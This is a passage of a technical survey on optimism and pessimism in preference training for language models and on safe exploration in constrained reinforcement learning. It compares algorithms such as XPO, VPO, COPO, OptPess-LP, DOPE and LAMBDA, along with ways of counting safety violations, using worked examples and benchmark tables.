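Online training produces fresh data even without a bonus. In online DPO, the current policy generates two responses, a rater compares them, and the policy trains on the result. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration and prove that it can fail even when there are only two responses to choose from. If the reference policy gives the better response a tiny probability, online DPO may never sample that response and so never learn that it is better. In their construction, with at least some fixed probability, every policy in the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds has a value at least 0.125 below the best. At $\beta = 0.01$ this is about 134,000 rounds.

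This is the greedy agent's problem from the bandit setting, except that the language model samples at random. It samples from a distribution learned in earlier training, which may give almost no probability to the response that would be most useful to try.

XPO adds the optimistic term to online DPO and draws only one response in each pair from the current policy, taking the other from the reference policy. The second change is necessary because drawing both from the current policy can leave the algorithm exploring too little, even when the reference policy covers the responses well. The number of comparisons XPO needs to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy grows as $C/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the range of the rewards. $C$ measures how well a single, ideally chosen distribution of responses could cover any response the candidate policies might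 produce. With two possible responses, $C$ is at most 2 for any reference policy, so the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ disappears.

Cen and colleagues prove that the regret of optimistic VPO grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as UCB's worst-case regret does, but their bound includes a factor of $e^{2C'+C'/\beta}$, where $C'$ is the limit on the reward parameters. With $C' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 163,000. Xie and colleagues note that their guarantee isn't exponential in $1/\beta$ and isn't limited to linear rewards. It still contains a factor exponential in the largest possible reward, which they regard as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. When one response is far better than another, raters almost always agree, so more comparisons add little information about the size of the gap.

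In a simulated problem with ten responses, Cen and colleagues compared VPO with the same method without the optimistic term. Averaged over 50 runs, VPO with a suitable $\alpha$ had slightly higher regret over the first 100 iterations but lower regret in the long run. Xie and colleagues tested XPO on a language model in what they call a preliminary evaluation. XPO matched versions of DPO with passive or heuristic exploration while using significantly less preference data.

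Both methods judge novelty by the policy's own probabilities. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, object that this doesn't track how confident the learned reward is about a given prompt and response. Their method, COPO, goes back to the upper confidence bound. When rewards are a linear function of known features, they show that adding such a bound gives regret proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors. In the special case of a finite table of prompts and responses, they turn the bound into a bonus of

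$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}},$$

where $N(x,y)$ counts how often the data contain response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With $\lambda = 1$, a new response earns the full bonus and one that has appeared 99 times earns a tenth of it.

A language model rarely produces the same long response twice, so a literal count would almost always be zero. COPO instead uses a small network to estimate a pseudo-count. Each time a response appears, COPO assigns it random coin flips of $+1$ or $-1$ and trains the network to predict them. The average of $N$ such flips is typically about $1/\sqrt N$ away from zero, so smaller predictions indicate that similar responses have appeared more often.

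Bai and colleagues report that COPO significantly improved Zephyr and Llama-3, two families of open models, on instruction-following and academic benchmarks. The guarantee for linear rewards doesn't extend to the network's counts. A bandit agent eventually runs out of untried arms, but a language model can always produce another strange response, so COPO depends on the network to give similar responses similar counts and on the KL penalty to rule out nonsense.

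### Training on a fixed set of comparisons

For the offline setting, Cen and colleagues prove that the gap between pessimistic VPO and the best policy shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons, if the data cover the best policy's responses well enough. They tested VPO on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by pairing each correct answer with three incorrect ones. On two Llama 2 chat models and Flan-T5-XL, VPO avoided overoptimization and performed consistently well against DPO and identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses. The test suits pessimism particularly well because the correct answer always wins, so the comparisons never contradict each other, which is one of the conditions under which DPO's loss fails to keep preferred responses likely.

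Fisch and colleagues bring back the separate reward model in a method called reward distillation. Developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons. They then train the policy with a squared-error loss so that the difference between its implicit rewards for two responses matches the difference between the reward model's scores. Because those scores are finite, training no longer drives any probability to zero.

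To make this pessimistic, they use a set of reward models and maximize the policy's worst-case improvement over the reference. A set that is too small may contain no good approximation to the true reward, but if the set is too large, almost any change will be penalized by some model in it, so the policy does not change. In theory, they find the solution by taking the best policy for each reward model and choosing the one closest to the reference. In practice, they train the policy to match whichever reward model it fits most easily, and add a penalty that pulls it towards the reference. This penalty is VPO's pessimistic term with the reference policy as the calibration distribution.

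Their main experiment tested what happens when the comparisons contain a misleading pattern. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons of summaries, and used its ratings as the truth. It rated the longer summary higher in 61% of pairs. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. For the pessimistic ensemble, they trained five reward models on subsets with different length biases. All the policies were versions of PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model.

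When the longer summary won half the time or less, every distillation method beat DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. DPO with the pessimistic term but without distillation did no better than the distillation methods.

The ensemble's success depended on how Fisch and colleagues built it. When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy often learned most from the reward models with the opposite bias. But these models existed only because the researchers knew length was the problem and deliberately varied it. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model's training brought no gains. A developer who doesn't know which misleading pattern the data contain can't be sure that any member of the ensemble is free of it.

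The gains were also modest when the comparisons contained no planted bias. On a dataset of helpfulness comparisons, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the policies beat their starting model at these rates.

| Method | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64.2% | 34.8% |
| Distillation from one reward model | 65.6% | 33.3% |
| Pessimistic ensemble | 65.8% | 32.9% |

Most of the small gain over DPO came from distillation, and the pessimistic ensemble added only 0.2 percentage points. In a direct comparison with DPO, it won 49.7% of the time and lost 46.9%.

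A different objection applies to all penalties that hold a policy near its reference with the same strength everywhere. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) consider a reference policy that is ideal on some prompts and poor on others. They prove, under mild assumptions, that if minimizing a loss such as DPO's or IPO's improves the policy where the reference is poor, it must also make the policy worse where the reference is ideal. Their theorem doesn't directly cover losses with an extra pessimistic term, but a single weight $\alpha$ has a similar limitation, since a value large enough to protect the policy where the reference is good also limits improvement where it is poor. An accurate uncertainty estimate for each response could in principle avoid this.

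All of these language-model experiments used models released between 2019 and 2024, and preference training has since become one stage among several. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe pipelines that combine preference training with imitation, reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can verify, and training on another model's outputs. They distinguish methods that make new behaviour possible from those that improve behaviour the model can already produce, and usually place offline preference training in the second group. A later stage can introduce behaviour that the reference policy never showed, so a response that pessimism suppressed may return. An exploration bonus may also be unnecessary if another stage has already supplied the missing responses. Single-stage experiments therefore don't settle how much optimism or pessimism would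 contribute to a current system.

### What this pessimism keeps safe

Pessimism in preference training protects the developer against trusting a high estimated reward that the data don't support. This is a worthwhile aim, but a different one from preventing harmful responses.

Suppose the common response in the two-response example gives dangerous instructions and the rare one is a refusal. Raters have seen the instructions many times and consider them as helpful as the refusal. With $\beta = 1$, the uncertainty penalty cuts the probability of the refusal from 10% to 4% and raises that of the dangerous response to 96%. The optimistic policy refuses 21% of the time, so it would also learn sooner if raters came to prefer the refusal. Pessimistic VPO with the reference as its calibration distribution would leave the dangerous response at 90%. Each method works as designed, because the reward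 estimate for the dangerous response is a reliable measure of what the raters prefer.

The pessimistic sign makes a model safer if its reference policy is already safe and harmful responses are rare in the data, because the penalty then keeps the model away from unfamiliar responses that happen to score well. The danger of the optimistic sign depends on how the model's responses are used. If they go only to a rater, a harmful response uses up a label and may distress the rater. If a response is a command that a computer carries out, it can do damage before a rater compares it with another response.

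Combining helpfulness and harm in one reward also lets a response offset its harm by being helpful enough. To be cautious about harm in particular, a developer needs a separate estimate of how harmful each response is, with its own upper bound.

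## Counting safety violations during training and after it

Even with a separate estimate of harm, a developer has to decide which harm to count, because the agent's policy changes many times during training. The developer can judge the final policy alone, judge each policy along the way, or add up the harm from all of them. The same training run can look safe by one of these measures and unsafe by another.

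### Six measures and one training run

Suppose training lasts $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, and the agent follows policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$. Let $C_k = V^{\pi_k}(c)$ be that policy's expected cost and $\tau$ the safety budget for an episode. Researchers use these measures, among others:

- the final policy's expected cost, $C_K$
- the signed sum of violations, $\sum_k (C_k - \tau)$, in which episodes under budget offset episodes over it
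- the positive sum, $\sum_k [C_k - \tau]_+$, where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise
- the largest violation, $\max_k [C_k - \tau]_+$
- the cost rate, which is all the cost incurred in training divided by the number of steps
- the probability that every episode stays within budget, $P(C_k \le \tau \text{ for all } k)$

Consider a run of 100 episodes, each 1,000 steps long, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. The first 50 episodes each have a cost of 35, and the last 50 each have a cost of 15. The signed sum of the differences from the budget is $50 \times 10 - 50 \times 10 = 0$, the sum of the positive differences is 500, and the largest violation is 10. The final policy has a cost of 15, so it looks safe. The cost rate over the run is 2,500 / 100,000 = 0.025, which equals the budget per step. The table compares this run with three others.

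| Costs of the 100 episodes | Final cost | Signed sum | Positive sum | Largest violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty at 35, then fifty at 15 | 15 | 0 | 500 | 10 | 0.025 |
| Fifty at 15, then fifty at 35 | 35 | 0 | 500 | 10 | 0.025 |
| All at 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| One at 525, then 99 at 15 | 15 | −490 | 500 | 500 | 0.020 |

The last run has the lowest signed sum and cost rate, although it contains by far the worst episode. Its positive sum equals that of fifty violations of 10 each.

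The sixth measure describes an algorithm, so a single run is only one piece of evidence about it. To show at 95% confidence that an algorithm stays within budget throughout training at least 95% of the time, a researcher would need 59 complete training runs that all stay within budget. Researchers therefore usually support such claims with a proof.

### Expected cost and the cost of one episode

All the costs in the table are expected costs. A policy with an expected cost of 25 may have a cost of 0 in 97.5% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 2.5%, where, for example, the robot is stuck in a forbidden area from the first step. This policy's expected cost never exceeds its budget, but over 100 episodes there is a 92% chance that at least one has a cost of 1,000.

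Liu and colleagues prove a "zero violation" guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the agent follows has an expected cost within budget. Because the guarantee limits only expected cost, individual episodes can still go far over budget.

A designer can constrain individual episodes instead. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) mentions two ways to do this. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some level, and a CVaR constraint limits the average cost of the highest-cost fraction of episodes. The worst 5% of episodes under the policy above have an average cost of 500, so a CVaR limit of 25 on that fraction would rule it out.

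Testing can also easily miss rare episodes with severe violations. If they made up 1% of all episodes, a test of 128 episodes would have a 28% chance of including none. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter test, with 10,000 episodes per method. An episode counts as safe only if every state satisfies every constraint, and the results include the largest violation in any episode.

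### How violations cancel

In many algorithms for CMDPs, the agent maximizes its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost, where $\lambda$ is called a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ after an episode over budget and lowers it after an episode under budget.

Suppose a delivery robot has a fast policy with reward 10 and cost 35, and a slow policy with reward 6 and cost 15. With a budget of 25, its best option is to pick one of the two with equal probability before each episode, for an expected reward of 8 and an expected cost of 25. But with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ on cost, the fast policy scores $10 - 35\lambda$ and the slow one $6 - 15\lambda$, so the robot prefers the fast policy whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.2 and the slow one whenever it is above. Each fast episode raises $\lambda$ and each slow episode lowers it, so the robot ends up alternating between costs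 of 35 and 15 forever. The signed sum of violations stops growing, while the positive sum rises by 10 every two episodes.

In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) drew attention to this problem, which they call "error cancellations", and analysed four optimistic algorithms. Two of them solve the whole constrained problem before each episode. Each plan therefore meets the budget in a model consistent with the data, and the real policy can exceed the budget only by as much as the model is wrong. Efroni and colleagues proved that the positive sum for these two algorithms grows no faster than $\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors. The other two need less computation because they instead adjust a Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty for violations, but for these they could bound only the signed sum. They left open whether a multiplier-based algorithm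 could do better, which mattered because many practical algorithms use multipliers.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, showed that a price-based algorithm can. They point out that driving too carefully in one episode doesn't make up for crashing into a wall in the episode before. Their algorithm adds a small reward for randomness in the policy and a penalty that pulls the price towards zero. In the delivery example, the robot would shift gradually from fast to slow as the price rose, so it could settle near the coin toss. Both additions distort the original problem, so they have to shrink as the planned number of episodes grows.

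The resulting bound on the positive sum grows as $K^{0.93}$. This also limits the number of seriously unsafe episodes, because if the positive sum is at most $B$, at most $B/\varepsilon$ episodes can have a violation of $\varepsilon$ or more. However, the bound on the average violation per episode shrinks very slowly. Halving it takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under a $\sqrt K$ bound.

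Müller and colleagues also ran simulations on a small, randomly generated CMDP in which reward and safety conflicted. The standard Lagrangian algorithm kept violating the constraint, and changing its learning rate affected the frequency of its oscillations but not their size. The oscillations diminished with the two additions, although the researchers had to tune the settings by experiment because the theoretical ones would have needed too many episodes to show a benefit.

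Later bounds are much tighter. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) bounds both the positive sum of violations and the corresponding sum of lost reward at order $\sqrt K$. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) keeps the positive sum of violations almost constant however long training lasts, but its bound on lost reward grows as $K^{5/6}$, faster than $\sqrt K$. Its algorithm tightens the budget by a safety margin that shrinks as the agent learns.

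Liu and colleagues used a shrinking margin earlier, for agents that don't know a safe policy in advance. Their "bounded violation" is the signed sum with negative totals set to zero, so the run with fifty episodes at 35 and fifty at 15 would still score 0. For that measure, the margins only have to offset the errors in total. Zuo and colleagues need a margin that shrinks no faster than the errors, because in their measure a surplus in one episode can't offset a violation in another.

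Preference training with a separate constraint on harm has the same gap. According to *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), earlier guarantees for this setting cover the average over training, not each intermediate policy.

Even with the positive sum, the theoretical results only stop an agent from offsetting one policy's violations with another policy, so a single policy can still offset its bad episodes with its good ones. If the delivery robot tosses its coin before every episode, about half its episodes still cost 35, but its positive sum is zero because the coin toss has an expected cost of 25. Judged by episode costs alone, this run is hardly safer than the alternating one.

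### What Safety Gym measured

Ray and colleagues built OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) as a common way to compare algorithms on safety during training as well as after it. In its simulated tasks, a robot moves to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box. The 18 benchmark tasks with constraints contain hazards such as forbidden areas, fragile vases and moving objects, in a new random layout each episode. Each step in which the robot does anything unsafe counts as one violation. The experiments set a limit of 25 violations per 1,000-step episode.

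The protocol records the final policy's average reward, its average cost, and the cost rate over all of training. Agents whose final policy has an average cost above the limit rank below all agents within it. Among agents within the limit, one ranks above another if it does better on reward or cost rate and no worse on the other measure.

Ray and colleagues chose the cost rate because a lower rate means that fewer unsafe things happened, and because it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They concede that a run with large oscillations can have the same rate as a steady one, and that a long run can average away a bad start. Both problems follow from a simple identity. If every episode has $H$ steps and costs match their expected values,

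$$\text{cost rate} = \frac{\tau}{H} + \frac{\text{signed sum}}{KH}.$$

The cost rate is therefore the signed sum in different units, and violations cancel in it in the same way.

The comparison covered five algorithms. Two are standard algorithms that ignore cost, PPO and TRPO, and two are versions of these that penalize cost using a Lagrange multiplier. The fifth, constrained policy optimization (CPO), computes a new penalty at every update to satisfy the constraint throughout training. The table gives averages over the 18 tasks, with PPO's results set to 1. "Violation" is the amount by which the final policy's cost exceeds the budget.

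| Algorithm | Reward | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a price | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a price | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The penalty-based methods ended close to the limit on safety violations and committed about a quarter as many as PPO during training, but they earned at most a third of PPO's reward. CPO failed to meet the constraint on almost every task, which contradicted earlier results on easier tasks. With the four-legged robot, PPO with a penalty earned no reward on average, although unconstrained PPO learned to walk. A robot may commit few violations because it hasn't learned to move, so a low count alone is weak evidence that an algorithm works well. The study used three runs per task and hand-tuned settings, so the large differences are more informative than the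 small ones.

### What recent benchmarks report

Benchmarks still focus on expected cost. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used successor to Safety Gym, as designed around budgets for expected total cost, and its limit is again 25. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) cite SafeOR-Gym, a 2025 benchmark built on operations research problems, as another example.

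CRAX has eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. Its main results cover only the final policy, which counts as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below the budget of 25. An appendix adds a measure of violations during training, which is the average amount by which cost exceeds the budget, divided by the budget. Costs below the budget count as zero excess, so they don't offset violations. The run with fifty episodes at a cost of 35 and fifty at 15 would score 0.2.

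Counting violations during training changes the comparison. On a task where a humanoid robot must keep to a speed limit, all four methods compared met the budget at the end, but three had exceeded it during training. One of them, P3O, overshot by more than the whole budget on average. P3O learned fastest overall and most often earned the highest reward of any safe policy in the main results, but it also had the most violations during training on all but one of the tasks where violations occurred. Two methods that adjust a penalty for violations as they train ended with similar results, but the one designed to damp oscillations violated less during training on every task where either did.

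The CRAX measure comes from evaluating the policy at points during training. Ray and colleagues had recommended counting violations across all of the agent's actual experience, because separate tests can miss harm that occurs while the agent explores.

Papers that propose new methods count violations in other ways. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports the share of training episodes whose own cost exceeds the limit, which would be 50% in the example. *CSPO* (2026) reports the share of epochs over the limit after the first 30% of training, along with the time the agent takes to get back under the limit. If each episode in the example were an epoch, this share would be 29%, because thirty of the fifty violations would be left out. Leaving out the start makes sense for judging whether an algorithm settles down, but on a physical robot the early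 violations would be as real as the later ones.

### Matching the measure to the harm

When an agent trains in a simulator, a collision harms nobody, and there is a good case against requiring zero violations. Unsafe episodes show the agent where the limits are. Ray and colleagues note that agents trained with standard methods that don't store past experience have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. Efroni and colleagues add that conservative methods that build up a budget before exploring are too cautious to perform well in practice.

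Tomilin and colleagues tested something close to the opposite approach on the hardest CRAX tasks. They trained agents to ignore cost for the first half of the training steps, then applied the constraint for the second half. On a walking task, this gave better results than applying the constraint throughout, which had produced policies that left much of the cost budget unused. But on a reaching task, three of the four methods exceeded the budget after the switch, so agents don't always unlearn the unsafe behavior they learned first.

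When an agent trains in a simulator, the most useful measures are the final policy's expected cost and the costs of its worst episodes. The developer should measure both on the exact policy that will be deployed. A guarantee about the average over training doesn't cover the last policy, which in the delivery example costs 35 or 15 depending on when training stops. If the developer picks the saved policy with the best test result, that result is likely to be too favourable, so the policy needs another test on new episodes. Even then, the policy may go over budget if the real environment differs from the simulator or changes later. Violations during simulated training still matter if the simulation tests an algorithm that will later learn on hardware, which is the use Ray and colleagues had in mind.

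On hardware, every training episode has real consequences, so the choice is mainly between the positive sum and the total cost. Ray and colleagues prefer to count all costs because, they argue, equal costs usually mean equal risk. But when defending constraints, they also argue that a system usually gets no meaningfully safer once it meets its safety requirement, which would be a reason to count only the excess. Total cost suits harms such as collisions, each of which does damage, while the positive sum is better for a component that tolerates some heat but wears out above a threshold.

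Zuo and colleagues give two examples of harm that can't be averaged out, and each needs a different measure. In a power grid, repeated violations build up mechanical or thermal stress, so the positive sum is a reasonable guide. In automated anaesthesia, a few severe breaches may cause irreversible harm. The largest violation in any single episode matters more there, because the positive sum can count fifty small breaches the same as one very large one.

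If one violation is irreversible, the relevant measure is the probability that it ever happens during training. Let the cost be 1 if an episode includes the violation and 0 otherwise, so that the expected cost is the violation's probability. This risk accumulates over episodes, so keeping it below 1% over 1,000 episodes requires a limit of about 0.00001 per episode. An agent can't meet such a limit by trial and error. As Müller and colleagues explain, no algorithm can explore an unknown CMDP without violations unless it makes further assumptions, because it can't know that an action is unsafe until it has tried it. The usual assumption is that the agent starts with a policy known to be safe.

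## Optimistic rewards with pessimistic safety constraints

An agent that starts with a known safe policy still needs a rule for trying others. The usual rule is to be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost, because errors in the two estimates have different consequences. If the agent overestimates an action's reward, it can correct the estimate by trying the action and loses little by doing so, as described earlier. If it underestimates the action's cost, it also finds out by trying it, but only after the harm has happened.

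The agent can still try B under this rule in the two-arm example with costs, where the rule seemed to cause lock-in, because the budget of 0.25 limits expected cost. B's cost could be as high as 0.779 a pull, but A's is at most 0.236, so picking B 2.5% of the time and A otherwise keeps the expected cost at or below 0.25. The agent then pulls B about once in 40 rounds, which narrows B's interval. Learning more about A can also let the agent pick B more often. If A's cost turns out to be 0.10, the agent can pick B 22% of the time without any new data about B.

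### OptPess-LP, line by line

Liu and colleagues adapted this idea from bandits to CMDPs in which the agent doesn't know the rewards, costs or transition probabilities. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, works on tasks that restart after every episode. There are $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, and rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step. The designer supplies the budget $\tau$, a strictly safe baseline policy $\pi_0$ and its expected cost $c_0$, or an upper bound on that cost. Before each of $K$ episodes, the algorithm does the following:

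1. For each state, action and step number, it counts the past visits $N$ and calculates the average reward $\hat r$, the average cost $\hat c$ and the observed frequencies $\hat P$ of the next states.
2. It calculates a half-width $\beta = \sqrt{Z/N}$, with $Z = \log(16S^2AHK/\delta)$, which it uses for all three estimates.
3. It adds a bonus to each reward estimate:
$$\bar r = \hat r + \left(1 + SH + \frac{4H(1+SH)}{\tau - c_0}\right)\beta.$$
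4. It adds a penalty to each cost estimate:
$$\bar c = \hat c + (1+SH)\,\beta.$$
5. It forms the safe set. If the baseline's own pessimistic cost is at least $(\tau + c_0)/2$, the set contains only the baseline. Otherwise it contains every policy whose pessimistic cost, calculated with $\hat P$, is at most $\tau$.
6. It finds the policy in the safe set with the highest optimistic reward, follows it for one episode and adds the results to its data.

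In the cost penalty, the 1 covers the error in the average cost, and the $SH$ covers the errors in the transition probabilities. Each of the $S$ next-state probabilities may be wrong by up to $\beta$, and the next state changes the later cost by at most $H$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the intervals hold. In that case, a policy's pessimistic cost is never below its true cost, so every policy in the safe set has an expected cost within budget.

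The last step is to solve a linear program, hence the "LP" in the name. Each variable is the probability that the agent is in a given state and takes a given action at a given step. A policy's expected reward and cost are weighted sums of these probabilities, and linear equations ensure that the probabilities at each step follow from those at the step before. With 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, there are 100 variables, so a computer can solve it quickly.

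### Why the reward bonus exceeds the cost penalty

Suppose $H = 10$, $S = 5$, $\tau = 5$ and $c_0 = 2$. The cost penalty is then $51\beta$ and the reward bonus is $731\beta$. An ordinary optimistic agent would need a bonus of only $51\beta$, because the errors in its reward estimates have the same two sources. The other $680\beta$ makes up for the policies that pessimism removes from the safe set.

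The regret proof for UCB1 relied on the best arm's score being at least its true mean, so that any arm the agent preferred looked at least that good. In a CMDP, pessimism may exclude the best policy, $\pi^*$, and the remaining policies may all look worse than $\pi^*$ really is. Liu and colleagues deal with this by considering a mixed policy that follows $\pi^*$ with probability $\gamma$ and the baseline otherwise. Let $e$ be the amount by which the agent overestimates the cost of $\pi^*$. The baseline's pessimistic cost is below $(\tau+c_0)/2$ by this stage, so the mixed policy is in the safe set if

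$$\gamma = \frac{\tau - c_0}{\tau - c_0 + 2e}.$$

With $e = 2$, this is 3/7, so the mixed policy may earn only 3/7 of the reward of $\pi^*$ if the baseline earns nothing. For the mixed policy to look as good as $\pi^*$, the bonus must raise the estimated reward of $\pi^*$ to at least 7/3 of its true value. In general, the bonus must add at least $2e/(\tau - c_0)$ times the true reward, and the true reward can be as high as $H$. The overestimate $e$ is at most $2(1+SH)$ times the sum of the half-widths that the agent expects along the path of $\pi^*$. Multiplying these factors gives a coefficient of $4H(1+SH)/(\tau-c_0)$, or 680, on that sum.

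### How an excluded policy gets into the safe set

Now suppose a policy has an estimated cost of 4 and a total penalty of 2. Its pessimistic cost is 6, so the safe set excludes it. The penalty shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so four times as much data would reduce it to 1, and the policy would just fit the budget of 5. The agent can't yet follow this policy in every episode, but it can collect data by following it in some. If the baseline's pessimistic cost has fallen to 3, following the new policy in two thirds of episodes and the baseline in the rest has a pessimistic cost of $\tfrac23 \times 6 + \tfrac13 \times 3 = 5$. The permitted share rises as the data accumulate and reaches 100% when the penalty has halved.

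The proof for OptPess-LP uses mixtures of two policies, but the algorithm itself never chooses between two policies at random. For each such mixture, the safe set contains a policy that randomizes its actions at each step and has the same expected reward and cost under $\hat P$. The linear program can choose that policy or one that has a higher optimistic reward estimate, and the reward bonus favours policies that take rarely tried actions.

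Mixing also explains why the agent starts with the baseline. Until it has enough data to show that the baseline is well within budget, it has no certified slack for trying anything else.

### The regret bound and the safety gap

With probability at least $1-\delta$, OptPess-LP's regret is at most of order

$$\frac{H^3}{\tau - c_0}\sqrt{S^3AK} \;+\; \frac{H^5S^3A}{\min\{(\tau-c_0)^2,\;\tau-c_0\}},$$

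ignoring logarithms. The regret still grows with the square root of the number of episodes, as it does for Efroni and colleagues' algorithms, which allow violations.

Halving the gap between the budget and the baseline's cost doubles the first term of the bound and, if the gap is already below 1, quadruples the second. A baseline that used the whole budget would leave no room for mixing, and the bound would be infinite. The bound doesn't depend on the baseline's reward, so by this measure a robot that stands still at no cost is a better starting point than one that works well at a cost close to the budget.

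The constants make OptPess-LP very slow to depart from the baseline. Suppose the running example has two actions, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the designer plans 100 million episodes. Even if every estimate were exactly right, the agent would have to follow the baseline for at least 3.5 million episodes before its pessimistic cost fell below 3.5, the level at which OptPess-LP can start to choose other policies.

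### DOPE

In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) simulated OptPess-LP and saw this slowness. The algorithm kept choosing the baseline for long stretches, so its regret grew linearly for most of the run. Their alternative, DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration), keeps the reward bonus and the cost penalty. It plans with the most favourable transition model in the confidence set, chosen together with the policy, rather than with the observed transition frequencies.

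A favourable model could underestimate a policy's cost. DOPE guards against this with a cost penalty large enough to cover the difference in expected cost between the chosen model and the true one. Because the chosen model provides some of the optimism, the reward bonus can be smaller relative to the penalty. In the running example, OptPess-LP's bonus is about 14 times its penalty. For DOPE, the ratio is 10 for errors in the reward and cost estimates and 3.3 for errors in the transitions.

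DOPE's regret bound is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt S$, and the bound on the time it spends using the baseline is smaller by a factor of about $S$ when the gap is below 1. For a task with 100 states, these factors are 10 and 100. The bounds omit constants, so they don't predict actual running times.

The tests included a toy problem with three states in a circle and a simulated media stream. In the media task, the agent tries to keep a playback buffer from running empty while using a fast but costly connection for at most half of the time steps on average. The baseline used only 20% of the budget. Over 20 runs of each task, DOPE never violated the constraint and left the linear phase much sooner than OptPess-LP. OptCMDP, one of Efroni and colleagues' algorithms, learned fastest on the media task but violated the constraint substantially.

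These results don't show how much of the gain comes from double optimism, because DOPE also uses intervals that are narrower when a transition is nearly certain. Bura and colleagues ran OptPess-LP with its original, wider intervals. This difference especially favors DOPE in the three-state problem, where every transition is certain.

They also tried different baselines, and less cautious ones gave somewhat lower regret. This is the opposite of what the dependence on the gap would suggest, presumably because these baselines performed better while the agent was still relying on them.

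### When the agent has no safe policy to start from

Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, requires only that a strictly safe policy with cost $c_0$ exists. The agent doesn't have to know what that policy is. Like the delivery robot described earlier, it puts a price on cost and adjusts it after each episode:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_k + \tilde V_k + \varepsilon_k - \tau\},$$

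where $\tilde V_k$ is the estimated cost of the policy it just chose. The agent estimates both reward and cost *optimistically*, so an untried action looks cheap as well as rewarding. All the pessimism is in the margin $\varepsilon_k$, which tightens the budget and shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\log k/k}$. The agent exceeds the budget in early episodes, and later episodes under budget compensate. It also avoids the linear program, because for any given price it can find its policy by working backwards from the last step.

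The leading term of the regret bound is the same as for OptPess-LP, and the net violation stays below a constant however long training lasts. As before, a bound on the net total doesn't limit the harm in any one episode. The constant can also be very large. In the running example, the margin takes about 960 million episodes to fall below half the gap, and the bound includes the largest possible violation over all of those episodes, so it doesn't limit the total violation in a shorter run.

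### LAMBDA and learned world models

An agent that sees the world through a camera can't count its visits to every state. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As et al., 2022) instead uses a neural network that predicts future states, rewards and costs. Its method, LAMBDA, approximates a probability distribution over the network's weights from how they vary during training. To evaluate a policy, LAMBDA samples five versions of the network and simulates the policy in each. It is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety because it uses the highest of the five reward estimates and, separately, the highest of the five cost estimates.

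The highest of five sampled cost estimates is only a rough upper bound, because the true cost would exceed all five one time in six even if the distribution over models were perfectly accurate.

As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks with a cost budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode. The table gives the final policy's average cost, the cost per 1,000 steps during training, and the final reward as a multiple of PPO's (PPO ignores cost).

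| Task | Final cost | Training cost | Reward relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 11.2 | 34 | 1.08 |
| PointGoal2 | 9.1 | 43 | 0.90 |
| CarGoal1 | 23.1 | 36 | 1.28 |
| PointPush1 | 21.4 | 17 | 0.20 |
| PointButton1 | 21.7 | 38 | 0.29 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 11.4 | 46 | 5.40 |

LAMBDA's final policies met the budget on all six tasks, and no other algorithm's did. But during training LAMBDA averaged 36, well over the budget, and was under it only on PointPush1, where it failed to learn to push a box to a goal because the box blocked the camera's view. With a partly transparent box, it solved the task safely. LAMBDA's average reward was 1.53 times PPO's, but only 0.75 times without DoggoGoal1, the task with the four-legged robot.

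LAMBDA's main safety advantage during training is that it trains for fewer steps. On PointGoal1, it accumulated about 34,000 units of cost over 1 million steps. TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier had a lower cost rate, but it trained for 10 million steps, which works out to about 285,000 units.

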